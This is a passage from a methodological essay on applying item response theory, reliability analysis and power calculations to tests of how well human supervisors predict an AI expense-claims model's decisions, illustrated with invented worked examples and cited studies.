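Showing people the right answer has drawbacks, though. The items still need balancing, because people can now name the right answer without effort. They may also still expect mistakes on difficult claims. The method can't be used for questions that have no right answer, like those in He and colleagues' study. It also makes the test less like the job, because a supervisor has to know the policy to notice that the model has broken it. On this version, someone who knew the model's habits but couldn't recognize a wrong decision would get full marks.

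The company could instead measure task skill separately, by having supervisors decide the same claims themselves and counting how many marks each would have earned by using their own decisions as predictions. Suppose two supervisors each predict 14 of the model's 20 decisions correctly. If the first supervisor's own decisions match the model's on 13 claims and the second's match on 10, the second has shown more knowledge of the model. In a related comparison, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) asked people to estimate their own performance and that of an AI or another person.

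The decisions should come from a separate session, because people who have just decided a claim may repeat their decision as a prediction. Even then, a difference of three claims out of 20 could easily be luck. It would also be a mistake to statistically remove whatever correlates with task skill. People who know the policy well may notice more of the model's errors and so understand it better, and the adjustment would remove some of the understanding the company wants to measure.

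Choosing items on which the strategies disagree avoids most of these problems, because none of the strategies then raises the score. The simplest way to do this would be to keep only the model's mistakes that people rarely make. In the earlier example, this would cut the supervisor's error rate on the model's mistakes from 25% to 5%, and a supervisor who gave their own answer would score 50% again. But it would also remove the mistakes that the supervisor and the model share, which are the ones oversight is most likely to miss.

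A better version keeps those claims and adds equally confusing ones that the model gets right. If supervisors wrongly decide 25% of the claims in both halves, their own answers match the model's on 75% of the claims it gets right and 25% of the claims it gets wrong, which averages 50%. Expecting mistakes on difficult claims also stops working, because both halves are equally difficult for people. The drawback is that this version needs a lot of piloting, because the company must have enough people decide each claim to tell which ones are confusing, and it will have to discard many claims to make the halves match.

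For questions without a right answer, researchers can apply the same principle to people's preferences. They would include some problems on which the system chooses as most people do and some on which it doesn't, so that predicting one's own choice helps on the first kind and hurts on the second.

Whether or not the company changes its items, it should report each supervisor's score alongside the score of the best strategy that requires no knowledge of the system. Hong and Roth's study shows how much this comparison can affect the interpretation of a score. Before they saw explanations, participants beat the strategy of repeating the starter answer by about 11 points when the changed question added relevant facts and by about 16 when it replaced a word. On questions with a changed presupposition, they scored about 17 points below the strategy of always reversing the starter answer. These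 differences are approximate because the flip rates used to calculate them come from a larger set of questions.

Subtracting the same floor from everyone's score doesn't change how people rank, so it can't correct for differences in task skill. Only a comparison with each person's own answers can correct for those differences. A high floor also leaves less room for scores to differ, so the scores are less precise.

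Someone can also score below the floor and still know something about the system. Of the two supervisors compared earlier, A scored 2 points above the 80% floor on ordinary claims and B scored 6 points below it, but B caught more than twice as many of the model's mistakes. On unbalanced items, the highest-scoring strategy is to never predict a mistake, but a supervisor who followed it would catch none.

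## Estimating item difficulty and personal ability

Percentages of correct predictions are hard to compare when people answer different items. The table shows five imaginary supervisors, two of whom saw only half of a four-item test.

| Supervisor | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| C | right | right | right | wrong | 75% |
| D | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
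| E | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 25% |
| F | right | right | not shown | not shown | 100% |
| G | not shown | not shown | right | wrong | 50% |

F's percentage is twice G's, but C matched F on items 1 and 2 and matched G on items 3 and 4, so all three may understand the expense model equally well.

Item response theory deals with this by estimating every item's difficulty and every person's ability together, from the whole table of right and wrong predictions.

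### From the Rasch model to a curve with a floor

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, Rasch gave each item a degree of easiness and each person an ability. Multiplying the two gives the odds of a right answer, so an ability of 2 and an easiness of 3 give odds of 6 to 1. Researchers now usually write the model with logarithms:

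*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *P* is the chance that a person predicts an item correctly, *θ* (theta) is the person's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and exp means "e to the power of". Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, in units called logits. A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% if their ability is one logit above the difficulty, and 88% if it is two logits above.

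A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most probable. Only the difference between *θ* and *b* matters, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged. Analysts usually fix the scale by setting the group's average ability to 0. A *θ* of 1 then means one logit above that group's average and does not measure how much the group understands.

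If everyone answers the same items, the Rasch model ranks people in the same order as their number of right answers. The model is worth using when people answer different items, or when the company wants to know how hard each item is.

The Rasch model assumes that all items separate able people from less able ones equally sharply. Van der Linden, in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, traces the next step to Frederic Lord, who in 1952 let items differ in this respect, and the one after that to Allan Birnbaum, who added a lower limit in 1968. The full formula is:

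*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The new symbol *a* is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability around *b*. The lower limit *c* is the chance of success for someone with very little ability. On a prediction test, *c* is the item's floor. When *c* is above zero, a person whose ability equals *b* succeeds more than half the time, because their chance of success is halfway between *c* and 100%.

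The table works through one item with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.

| | No floor | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance of success at *θ* = 1 | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Chance of success at *θ* = −1 | 18% | 59% | 67% |
| Information at *θ* = 0 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Standard error at *θ* = 0 with 40 such items | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

Without a floor, the stronger person is 64 percentage points more likely to succeed than the weaker one. A floor of 0.5 halves the gap to 32 points.

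### What the floor costs

*Information* measures how much one answer narrows the estimate of a person's ability. It is the square of the curve's slope divided by *P*(1 − *P*), so steeper curves give more information. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. Forty items with about 0.19 each give a total of 7.5 (0.19 is rounded), so the standard error is roughly 1/√7.5, or 0.37.

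In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) worked out how much is lost to a floor on a different kind of test, in which candidates do a job with an AI assistant. They assume that people who have the skill succeed and that everyone else hands in the assistant's answer unchanged, which succeeds with probability *c*. If *F* is the chance that someone has the skill, their chance of success is *F* + (1 − *F*)*c*. This is Birnbaum's formula again, and it also applies to supervisors who fall back on guessing or on the policy.

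When a person's ability equals an item's difficulty, an item with a floor of *c* provides (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*) as much information as it would with no floor. That is one third at *c* = 0.5 and one quarter at *c* = 0.6, so the company would need 120 or 160 items, respectively, to match the precision of 40 items with no floor. Ordinary multiple-choice tests lose less information because their *c* is typically below 0.3, according to *Module 7 Dichotomous IRT Models A Comparison* (2025), a teaching text.

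Suppose the company's estimates for two supervisors near the middle of the scale differ by one logit. With no floor, this difference is 3.4 times its standard error, which is convincing evidence that their abilities differ. With a floor of 0.5 it is 1.9 times, and with 0.6 it is 1.7 times, so the difference could plausibly be due to luck.

Estimates are least precise for weaker supervisors, because more of their right answers come from the fallback. On the 40-item test with *c* = 0.5, the standard error is 0.41 for someone at *θ* = 1 and 0.69 for someone at *θ* = −1. If the company mainly wants to find people who shouldn't supervise the expense model, it needs easier items. Forty items with a difficulty of about −1.3 would reduce the standard error at *θ* = −1 to 0.35.

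Individual items can also have very different floors even when the floor for the whole test is 50%. For the supervisor described earlier, who shared some of the expense model's confusions, the floor was 95% on the claims the model gets right and 25% on those it gets wrong. Setting *c* to these values leaves 3% of the information in the first group of items and 60% in the second, so almost all the test's information about such a supervisor's knowledge of the model would come from the claims the model gets wrong.

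People with a mistaken idea of the system can do worse than guessers, as Hong and Roth's participants did on presupposition flips, because someone who is confidently wrong doesn't fall back on a guess. Birnbaum's formula can't represent this, since its curve never drops below *c*.

### Hard to answer and hard to predict

The difficulty *b* measures how hard it is to predict the system's response, which can be easy even when the question put to the system is hard. The expense model may fail on an illegible receipt in a foreign language, but if every supervisor expects that, the item is easy. The €70 client dinner is a hard item because the model's refusal surprises people, even though any accountant who reads the note can decide the claim correctly.

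Methods that forecast an AI system's success estimate the difficulty of the question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* rates questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of a subject, and compares these demands with the system's abilities. In the paper's example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4. The company could use such ratings to look for good items. Predictions should be hardest for claims where the ratings and the supervisors' expectations disagree.

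Recent evidence suggests that expecting a system to struggle where people do is becoming a less reliable way to predict its failures. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 competition mathematics problems whose difficulty for school students was already known. They trained probes, simple statistical models that read a language model's internal activity before it answers, to estimate how often the model would succeed. The probe's estimate of difficulty had a rank correlation with difficulty for students of about 0.65 when gpt-oss-20b reasoned only briefly, and about 0.45 when it reasoned at length.

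Some of that fall may come from how it was measured, because longer reasoning leaves fewer failures to rank and Lugoloobi and colleagues ran this model only five times on each problem. The probes still predicted the model's failures better than student difficulty did at every level of reasoning. For the expense company, changing the model's reasoning setting could therefore change which items are hard to predict, even if the answer key stays the same.

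The company also cannot rely on a language model to estimate how hard people will find an item. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a comparison on 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil, in which ten language models systematically underestimated the difficulty. Models can rank questions roughly by difficulty, but their accuracy varies widely between subjects and tests.

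### Explaining difficulty by an item's design

The company knows a good deal about its items before anyone answers them, because it chose their features. Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model uses this knowledge by treating an item's difficulty as the sum of its features' effects. Fischer devised the model to explain the difficulty of intelligence-test items by the mental operations they require, and later discussed it in a paper in Weiss's *Proceedings of the 1979 Computerized Adaptive Testing Conference* (1980).

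For counterfactual items, the company could use four features. The effects in the table are invented.

| Feature of the item | Effect on *b* |
|---|---:|
| The expense model is wrong about the changed claim | +1.2 |
| The decision flips | +0.5 |
| Each change to the claim after the first | +0.4 |
| Each 10-point fall in how often the model gives its most common decision | +0.3 |

In this example, difficulty starts at −1.0 for a single change that leaves a correct and perfectly stable decision in place. If the refused €70 client dinner becomes a €45 dinner, the model correctly approves it. This flip adds 0.5, so *b* is −1.0 + 0.5 = −0.5. If an approved €45 dinner without clients becomes a €70 dinner with clients, the model wrongly refuses it. This item has two changes, a flip, and a mistake, so *b* is −1.0 + 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.1. With *a* = 1 and a floor of 0.5, an average supervisor would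 get the first item right 81% of the time and the second 62% of the time.

Real effects can be larger than these. The range from 36% to 82% across Hong and Roth's types of change is about 2.1 logits if we ignore differences between participants and any floor.

An equation like this would help most when the company has to replace items, because it could estimate the difficulty of new ones before anyone is tested on them. But the number of items limits its accuracy. Suppose items with identical features still differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of 0.8. With 10 flips and 10 non-flips, the estimated effect of a flip would have a standard error of 0.36 even if a million people took the test, so an estimated effect of 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The company would have to write more items to estimate the effect more precisely.

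Test developers distinguish features that should change an item's difficulty from surface details that shouldn't, such as the name of a restaurant. Peh and colleagues point out that details that don't matter to people can still change what an AI does. So if the company writes a new version of an item by changing only the restaurant's name, it has to run the expense model again before treating the two versions as equivalent.

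### Several items from one starter

All these formulas assume local independence, meaning that once we know a person's ability, their answer to one item doesn't help us predict their answer to another. Counterfactual items often violate this assumption. For example, a supervisor who overlooks the clients in the €70 dinner may get all three items built from it wrong for the same reason.

If the analysis treats the three answers as independent evidence, it will overstate the certainty of the supervisor's ability estimate. Suppose the company builds its 20 counterfactual items from five starters, four items each, and answers about the same starter have a correlation of 0.3 after controlling for ability. The 20 items then provide about as much information as 20/(1 + 3 × 0.3) = 10.5 independent ones.

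The best protection is to use each starter once. If good starters are scarce, the company can treat the items from one starter as a single unit, or *testlet*, and score it from 0 to 4. It could instead add a term to the formula for how well each person understood each starter, but a handful of answers per starter is very little evidence for estimating that term. Anyone reanalyzing data like Chen and colleagues', with ten follow-up questions per explanation, or Hong and Roth's, with seven changes per starter, would face the same issue when analyzing it person by person.

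### Task skill and items on which better overseers do worse

Knowledge of the policy helps supervisors predict the model's correct decisions but can mislead them about its mistakes. The company can represent this by replacing *θ* − *b* with *θ* + *ks* − *b*, where *s* is the person's skill at deciding claims and *k* is the effect of that skill on predicting the item. *k* should be positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong.

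In a balanced test, these effects may cancel out in the total score but still distort the estimates for individual items. The separate session in which supervisors decide the claims themselves would provide the data on *s*. Without it, analysts could mistake knowledge of the policy for knowledge of the model on half the items.

Knowing more about the model can lower a person's score on some items. A supervisor who learns that the model overlooks notes will predict mistakes on claims with notes, and will therefore be wrong about the ones the model decides correctly, which a supervisor who hasn't noticed the problem will get right.

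In the formula, such an item has a negative *a*, so its curve falls as ability rises. Analysts usually rule this out by requiring *a* to be above zero. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring AI systems, argues that the standard rising curve suits capabilities but not propensities, because some tasks require a propensity to be neither too weak nor too strong. An overseer's readiness to expect mistakes seems to be such a propensity, since too little leads to missed errors and too much leads to false alarms.

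When stronger overseers do worse than weaker ones on an item, the company should first run the model again to check the answer key, then look for misleading wording. If the key is right and the wording is clear, it should keep the item. Deleting every such item would remove the ones that people get wrong by predicting too many mistakes, so overly suspicious people would score better than they should.

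Signal detection theory, which Peh and colleagues use for tasks that involve checking an AI's work, gives separate estimates of how well a person can tell mistakes from correct decisions and how readily they predict a mistake. The first quantity, *d*′, is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve.

This changes how supervisors A and B compare on the balanced forward test. Supervisor A predicted 30% of the model's mistakes and raised false alarms on 5% of its correct decisions, which gives a *d*′ of 1.12. Supervisor B predicted 70% of the mistakes with false alarms on 25% of the correct decisions, which gives 1.20. B's total was ten percentage points higher, but almost all of the difference came from B's greater readiness to predict a mistake. The company might be able to get A to predict much as B does by telling A how serious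 a missed mistake is.

### How many people the estimates need

*Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability* (Linacre, 1994) gives rules of thumb for the Rasch model. With *N* people, the standard error of an item's difficulty ranges from 2/√*N* when the items suit the group to 3/√*N* when they are much too easy or too hard. The table gives Linacre's recommended sample sizes. The last column triples them because a known floor of 0.5 removes about two thirds of the information about an item's difficulty, as it does for a person's ability.

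| Precision of each item's difficulty | People needed | With a floor of 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Within 1 logit, 95% confidence | 30 | 90 |
| Within 1 logit, 99% confidence | 50 | 150 |
| Within half a logit, 95% confidence | 100 | 300 |
| Within half a logit, 99% confidence | 150 | 450 |

For high-stakes uses, Linacre recommends 250 people, before any allowance for a floor.

More complex formulas require far more people. Thissen and Wainer (1983), in *Item Response Theory*, calculated how many people it takes to estimate a difficulty with a standard error of 0.05. The least favorable items in the usual range required 2,500 people for the Rasch model, 7,500 when also estimating *a*, and 67,000 when estimating *c* as well. Few companies need such precision. A standard error of 0.25 takes 25 times fewer people, or about 100, 300 and 2,700. The figure of 100 agrees with Linacre's for half a logit,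 but all three are minimums because the calculation assumes that the formula is correct and that everyone's ability is already known.

Estimating *c* requires a large sample because few people of low ability answer any given item, and only their answers show where the curve levels off. Even a large sample may not be enough to determine *c*. *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model* (2009) describes two researchers who analyze the same test with different versions of the formula and reach opposite conclusions about whether students guess.

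The company can avoid the problem by fixing *c* in advance. Bert Green suggested this in a comment printed in Weiss's conference volume, asking why analysts didn't just set *c* to 0.20, 0.25, or whatever seemed reasonable. The company can choose a value on better grounds by giving the prediction test to people who know the policy but have never seen the expense model's decisions. Van der Linden argues that when people can guess, even a rough value above zero is easier to defend than leaving *c* out.

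Estimating *a* for each item can also make results worse when few people take the test. In another paper in the same volume, Lord compared the Rasch model with the version that includes *a*, on tests of 10 and 15 items. The Rasch model did slightly better when the items were estimated from fewer than about 100 to 200 people. His calculations had no floor, so the threshold for a prediction test is probably higher.

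The sensible choice for most prediction tests is therefore a Rasch model with a fixed floor, in which *a* is 1 for every item. A company with several hundred test-takers could let *a* vary, but should do so only if the simpler model clearly fits badly.

Five supervisors are too few to estimate item difficulty with these models. They would give 200 answers to 40 items, and the full formula would require estimating 125 numbers from them, one for each person and three for each item. The Rasch model would require only 45, but Linacre advises at least eight right and eight wrong answers for every item, which five people can't provide. The company could first give the items to a few hundred other employees who have studied the same examples of the model's decisions, then use the resulting difficulties to score the supervisors. If it can't, it should give all five supervisors the same items and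 report how many each got right.

Those other employees don't each need to answer every item. In *Example 1* (2024), a worked example for planning a pilot, Schroeders and Gnambs split 30 items into two versions of 18, with six items in both so that the two versions can be put on one scale. To choose a sample size, they simulate 438 sets of answers for each of several sizes between 100 and 600 people and check how far the estimated difficulties are from the true ones. The company could run the same simulation with its own floor included.

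Shared items can't link tests of two different systems so easily. If the company replaces the expense model, the same claim needs a new answer key, and its difficulty may change even if both models make the same decision.

### The ability people attribute to an AI

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly and colleagues (2023) applied item response theory to people's beliefs about an AI. They recruited 203 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they and another agent had each got right. The other agent was an AI for some participants and a person for others.

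A third of the participants received no feedback. On average, they rated the AI 3.0 points out of 12 above themselves, and another person only 0.8 points above themselves. The other participants saw the real scores after every set. Their estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even after all 16 sets, they rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 points higher than a person who had done equally well.

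Kelly and colleagues modeled each estimate as depending on the ability the participant attributes to the agent, minus the difficulty they think the questions have for it. A version with a separate ability for each topic predicted later estimates better than one with a single ability. So participants noticed strengths and weaknesses, but they expected an AI's abilities in the four topics to be much more alike than a person's.

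The researchers also tested whether people use their own experience of a question set to judge how hard it is for someone else. A model that assumes they do fitted best when people judged other people, but a model with separate difficulties fitted slightly better when they judged the AI. This is consistent with Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people rely less on human difficulty when they judge ChatGPT.

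This analysis estimates the ability a participant attributes to the AI. The estimate can be high because the participant is well informed or because they are easily impressed, so it doesn't measure how well they can predict the AI's behavior. For example, two supervisors could both be right about the expense model's average accuracy but differ in how well they predict when it will be right. Each predicts that the model will be right on a type of claim if they think it gets that type right more often than not.

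| | Amounts | Employees' notes | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| How often the expense model is right | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| How often H thinks it is right | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| How often J thinks it is right | 95% | 35% | 65% |
| H's correct predictions | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| J's correct predictions | 90% | 60% | 75% |

J predicts better because J knows where the mistakes are.

Researchers could combine the two kinds of analysis by collecting three things for the same claims: the system's real results, each person's estimate of how often it is right on each type of claim, and that person's predictions on single items. Comparing the estimates with the results would show how far each person misjudges the system's overall ability and how closely perceived difficulty follows real difficulty. Researchers could then test which of these explains differences in *θ*, the ability to predict. If judging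 relative difficulty matters more, training should concentrate on where the system fails, and general warnings about its accuracy would achieve little.

Kelly and colleagues' participants seem to have been more like H than J. After four rounds of questions with feedback, their estimates for the less accurate AI still varied less across topics than its real scores did.

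## How many items, people and model runs a dependable score needs

One of the company's supervisors scores 30 out of 40 on the expense-claims test and another scores 24. The test's reliability shows how much of that gap to expect on a second test built from the same blueprint.

Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus error. The true score is the average someone would get over an endless series of comparable tests. Reliability is then:

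reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of error)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to picture because it has the same units as the scores.

### The reliability of a 40-item test

In a hypothetical example, a few hundred employees take the test and get 65% of the items right on average. The company can split the variance of their right and wrong answers into three parts.

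| Source | Variance | Standard deviation | What it reflects |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| People | 0.010 | 10 points | Some people predict the model better than others |
| Items | 0.0275 | 17 points | Some items are harder for everyone |
| Residual | 0.19 | 44 points | Luck, and one person's knowledge of one particular kind of claim |

The three variances add up to 0.2275 (0.65 × 0.35), the variance of any set of right-or-wrong answers in which 65% are right.

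A person's score averages 40 answers, which divides the residual variance by 40 and leaves 0.00475. Reliability is 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.00475) = 0.68. The standard error of one person's score is the square root of 0.00475, or about 7 percentage points.

The variance between items doesn't count as error because all the supervisors answer the same items, so a hard item lowers everyone's score equally. If each supervisor got a different random set, some sets would be harder than others, the error variance would rise to (0.0275 + 0.19)/40 = 0.0054, and reliability would fall to 0.65. The difference is small here, but it would be larger if the items varied more in difficulty.

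The two supervisors scored 75% and 60%. The standard error of a difference between two people is about 10 points, so their 15-point gap is one and a half standard errors. If true scores follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of the true gap is 0.68 × 15, or about 10 points, and there is roughly a 90% chance that the higher scorer really is better. That might be enough to choose who supervises the model first, but it is weak evidence for telling the other person that they can't do the job.

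More items help, but with diminishing returns.

| Items | Standard error of one score | Reliability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 9.7 points | 0.51 |
| 40 | 6.9 points | 0.68 |
| 76 | 5.0 points | 0.80 |
| 171 | 3.3 points | 0.90 |

If the company reports forward and counterfactual items separately, each score is based on 20 items and has a standard error of almost 10 points, as in the first row.

These reliabilities depend on the people tested as well as on the test, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) points out. If the company gave the same 40 items to experienced supervisors whose true scores had a variance of only 0.005, reliability would fall to 0.51, even though each score would be as precise as before. A company that wants to know how far to trust one person's score should therefore also look at the standard error.

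If the company only needs to decide whether someone is above or below a pass mark, it can be surer about people whose scores are far from the mark. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of reliability for pass-or-fail decisions, which adds the squared distance between the group's mean and the pass mark to the true variance. When everyone gets a different set of items, this reliability is 0.65 for a pass mark of 65% and 0.86 for a pass mark of 50%.

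All these calculations require an estimate of the variance between people, which takes more than a few supervisors. If five people took the 40-item test and the estimated reliability was 0.68, the 95% confidence interval would run from below 0.1 to 0.96. With 30 people it would run from 0.49 to 0.82, and with 100 people from 0.58 to 0.76. The company could get these people from the pilot used to estimate item difficulty.

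With few people, the estimated variance can be negative. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which splits up the variance in measurements of AI models' preferences, sets such estimates to zero but reports which ones were negative, because they show that the design couldn't separate that source of variance from noise. It also recommends checking what the same method returns on data with no real effect. The company could simulate employees of equal ability and count how often the analysis still finds differences between them.

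### Occasions, runs and versions

The residual variance combines everything that isn't a general difference between people or items. Generalizability theory splits it by giving each source of error its own variance. Rocha and colleagues describe how researchers first estimate how much each source contributes, then use the estimates to work out how many items, sessions or other repetitions a test needs.

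Someone may score badly because they slept badly. Suppose people's scores shift from day to day with a variance of 0.001, which is a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the company wants a score that holds on other days, this variance counts as error, and a 40-item test taken in one session has a reliability of 0.63. Splitting the same 40 items between two days raises the reliability to 0.66.

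If everyone takes the test only once, the company can't detect this variance, and the analysis counts it as part of the true differences between people. Someone who was tired that day looks like someone who understands less. Rocha and colleagues call a source of variance like this a *hidden facet*. It usually makes a test look more reliable than it is.

In the AI-assisted tests that Peh and colleagues study, each candidate gets a separate random output from the AI, which adds error to each person's score. On the expense test, everyone is scored against the same answer key, but the model's randomness can still cause errors in that key. Those errors take marks from the people who know the model best.

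Suppose, as before, that the model gives its most common decision in 95% of runs on half the claims and in 65% of runs on the other half. If the company runs each claim once, the answer key will contain the less common decision on about 8 of the 40 claims. Better supervisors are more likely than weaker ones to be marked wrong on those 8, which offsets their advantage on 8 of the other 32. The differences between people therefore shrink to (32 − 8)/40, or 60%, of what they would be if the key always contained the most common decision. The variance between people shrinks to 0.6², or 36%, of 0.010, which is 0.0036, while the error variance stays at 0.00475. Reliability falls to 0.0036 / (0.0036 + 0.00475) = 0.43.

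More runs make the majority key more accurate. The table assumes that better supervisors have the same advantage on stable and unstable claims.

| Runs per claim | Unstable claims with the wrong key | Reliability of 40 items |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 35% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 24% | 0.55 |
| 11 | 15% | 0.60 |
| 21 | 8% | 0.64 |
| 51 | 1% | 0.67 |

With a single run per claim, the company would need about 211 items to reach a reliability of 0.80, compared with 76 if the key were perfect. Running the model 51 times on each of 40 claims takes 2,040 runs, which probably cost much less than having every supervisor answer 135 more items. The company can save money by starting with 11 runs per claim and adding more only where the vote is close.

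Model version is another hidden facet in almost any prediction test, because the answer key comes from only one version. Some supervisors may know the current version's habits especially well. Suppose the variance of 0.010 reflects understanding that carries over across versions, and people's standing also shifts between versions with a variance of 0.003. A 40-item test on one version then generalizes to other versions with a coefficient of 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.003 + 0.00475) = 0.56.

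The company wouldn't discover this by testing people on only one version. It would calculate a variance of 0.013 between people and a reliability of 0.73. That reliability is correct if the company only wants to know who understands the current version and will test everyone again after an update. It is much too high if the company plans to rely on the scores for years.

Adding items can't solve this problem, because even with unlimited items on one version, the coefficient would reach only 0.010/0.013 = 0.77. Splitting the 40 items between two versions raises the coefficient from 0.56 to 0.62, because each supervisor's luck with one version partly averages out.

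### Why one person's gain is hard to measure

Suppose the company trains its supervisors and wants to know who has improved. It gives them one 40-item test before the course and a comparable one afterwards. Each test has a reliability of 0.68, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.55.

*Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives the formula for the reliability of a gain when both tests have the same spread of scores. We add the two reliabilities, subtract twice the correlation, and divide by 2 minus twice the correlation:

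(0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.55) / (2 − 2 × 0.55) = 0.26 / 0.90 = 0.29

Subtracting people's scores before the course from their scores after it removes most of the differences between people, because someone who was good before the course is usually still good after it. But the errors of the two tests combine into an error of about 10 points, while people's true gains differ by only about 6.

If the average supervisor gains 5 points and one supervisor gains 15, the best estimate of that supervisor's true gain is 5 + 0.29 × 10, or about 8 points. To measure individual gains with a reliability of 0.80, the company would need about 400 items in each test.

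Gains can be measured reliably if both tests are very reliable and the course helps some people much more than others. If it helps everyone equally, the reliability of the gains will be near zero however good the tests are, because people's true gains don't differ.

The same problem arises when comparing a supervisor's predictions with their own decisions on the same claims. This comparison is also a difference between two scores, and people who know the policy well will often do well on both.

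Psychologists have found large effects on tasks that rank people poorly. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested people twice, three weeks apart, on several well-known tasks. In one task, people press a key to show which way an arrow points while the arrows above and below it point the same way or the opposite way. People respond more slowly when the arrows conflict. In the first group of students, response times had a reliability of 0.74 with matching arrows and 0.66 with conflicting ones, but the difference between the two times had a reliability of only 0.40.

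In another task, people saw a large letter made up of small letters and named either the large letter or the small ones. They were consistently faster with the large letter, and the advantage was about the same size in both sessions, but its reliability was 0. Hedge and colleagues explain that experimenters like tasks on which everyone shows a similar effect, but that this similarity makes the tasks poor at telling people apart.

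A group's average gain is much easier to measure, because individual errors largely cancel. Observed gains in the training example have a standard deviation of about 11.5 points. The average over 100 supervisors therefore has a standard error of 11.5/√100, or about 1.2 points, so an average gain of 5 points would be easy to distinguish from zero. With five supervisors, the standard error would be about 5 points, so the company couldn't tell whether the course had worked.

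Unreliable scores also cause problems in group studies. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* criticizes papers that treat reliability as a concern only for research on individuals. If researchers compare trained supervisors with a separate untrained group, measurement error spreads out the scores in both groups and makes the difference between them harder to detect. With a reliability of 0.68, the researchers need about 1.5 times as many people as they would with perfectly reliable scores.

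### Items are a sample too

The standard error of 1.2 points accounts for a different group of supervisors but not for a different set of claims. Researchers who compare explanation methods usually want conclusions that hold for new supervisors and new claims. An explanation tool might help people predict decisions about client dinners but mislead them about late receipts, so its average benefit depends on how many claims of each kind the test includes.

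Frossard and Renaud (2020), in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, show what happens if researchers ignore this. They imagine many laboratories that each choose their own pictures of landscapes and houses and time how quickly people recognize the landscapes. Each laboratory also checks whether recognition speed depends on a picture's file size being an odd or even number of bytes. It obviously doesn't, but in any one set of pictures, the odd-sized ones will by chance be slightly easier or harder to recognize. With enough participants, nearly every laboratory will find a statistically significant effect, with half concluding that people recognize odd-sized pictures faster and half that they recognize them more slowly.

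The remedy is to treat both people and items as random samples in the analysis, by estimating how much the effect varies across each. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2016) gives formulas for many designs, including one that would have suited Hong and Roth's study. In that design, each person sees explanations on half of their items, and the halves are swapped for other people.

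Suppose the true average benefit of an explanation tool is 5 points. The benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 6 points and between items with a standard deviation of 15, and each person answers 40 items. Written in terms of these full gains (Judd and colleagues use half-gains), the squared standard error of the average benefit is:

4 × 0.19 / (people × 40) + 0.06² / people + 0.15² / items

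*Power* is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant effect when a real effect exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. The power figures here use a normal approximation, so the true values are slightly lower.

| People | Items in the study | Standard error | Power for a 5-point gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 40 | 3.2 points | 35% |
| 200 | 40 | 2.6 points | 49% |
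| Unlimited | 40 | 2.4 points | 56% |
| 50 | 160 | 2.4 points | 54% |
| 200 | 160 | 1.6 points | 88% |

With only 40 items, no number of people is enough to make a score dependable. Spreading 50 people's answers over 160 items, with four groups that each answer a different 40, helps almost as much as recruiting an unlimited number of people. It takes no more of the participants' time, but someone has to write 120 more items. Judd and colleagues think many researchers mistakenly believe that power depends mainly on the number of participants. They cite one research area where the average study had 80 participants respond to only 12 targets, such as faces or words.

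An analysis that treats the 40 items as fixed would miss all this and would often find benefits that don't exist. If the tool had no average benefit across all possible claims, such an analysis should report a significant effect in 5% of studies, but it would do so in about 19% of studies with 50 people, 42% with 200 and 70% with 1,000.

Small studies also overstate the effects they detect. With 50 people and 40 items, a gain must exceed about 6.2 points to be significant, so every study that detected the true 5-point gain would overstate it. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that typical studies of human ratings in language processing were too small to detect small differences between models. They recommend checking the design in advance by simulation. Researchers generate thousands of artificial datasets with an assumed effect,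 run the planned analysis on each, and count how often it detects the effect. For a prediction study, each artificial dataset needs new simulated people and items. How much the benefit varies between items is the hardest number to guess, so researchers should try several values or estimate it from a pilot.

### After a model update

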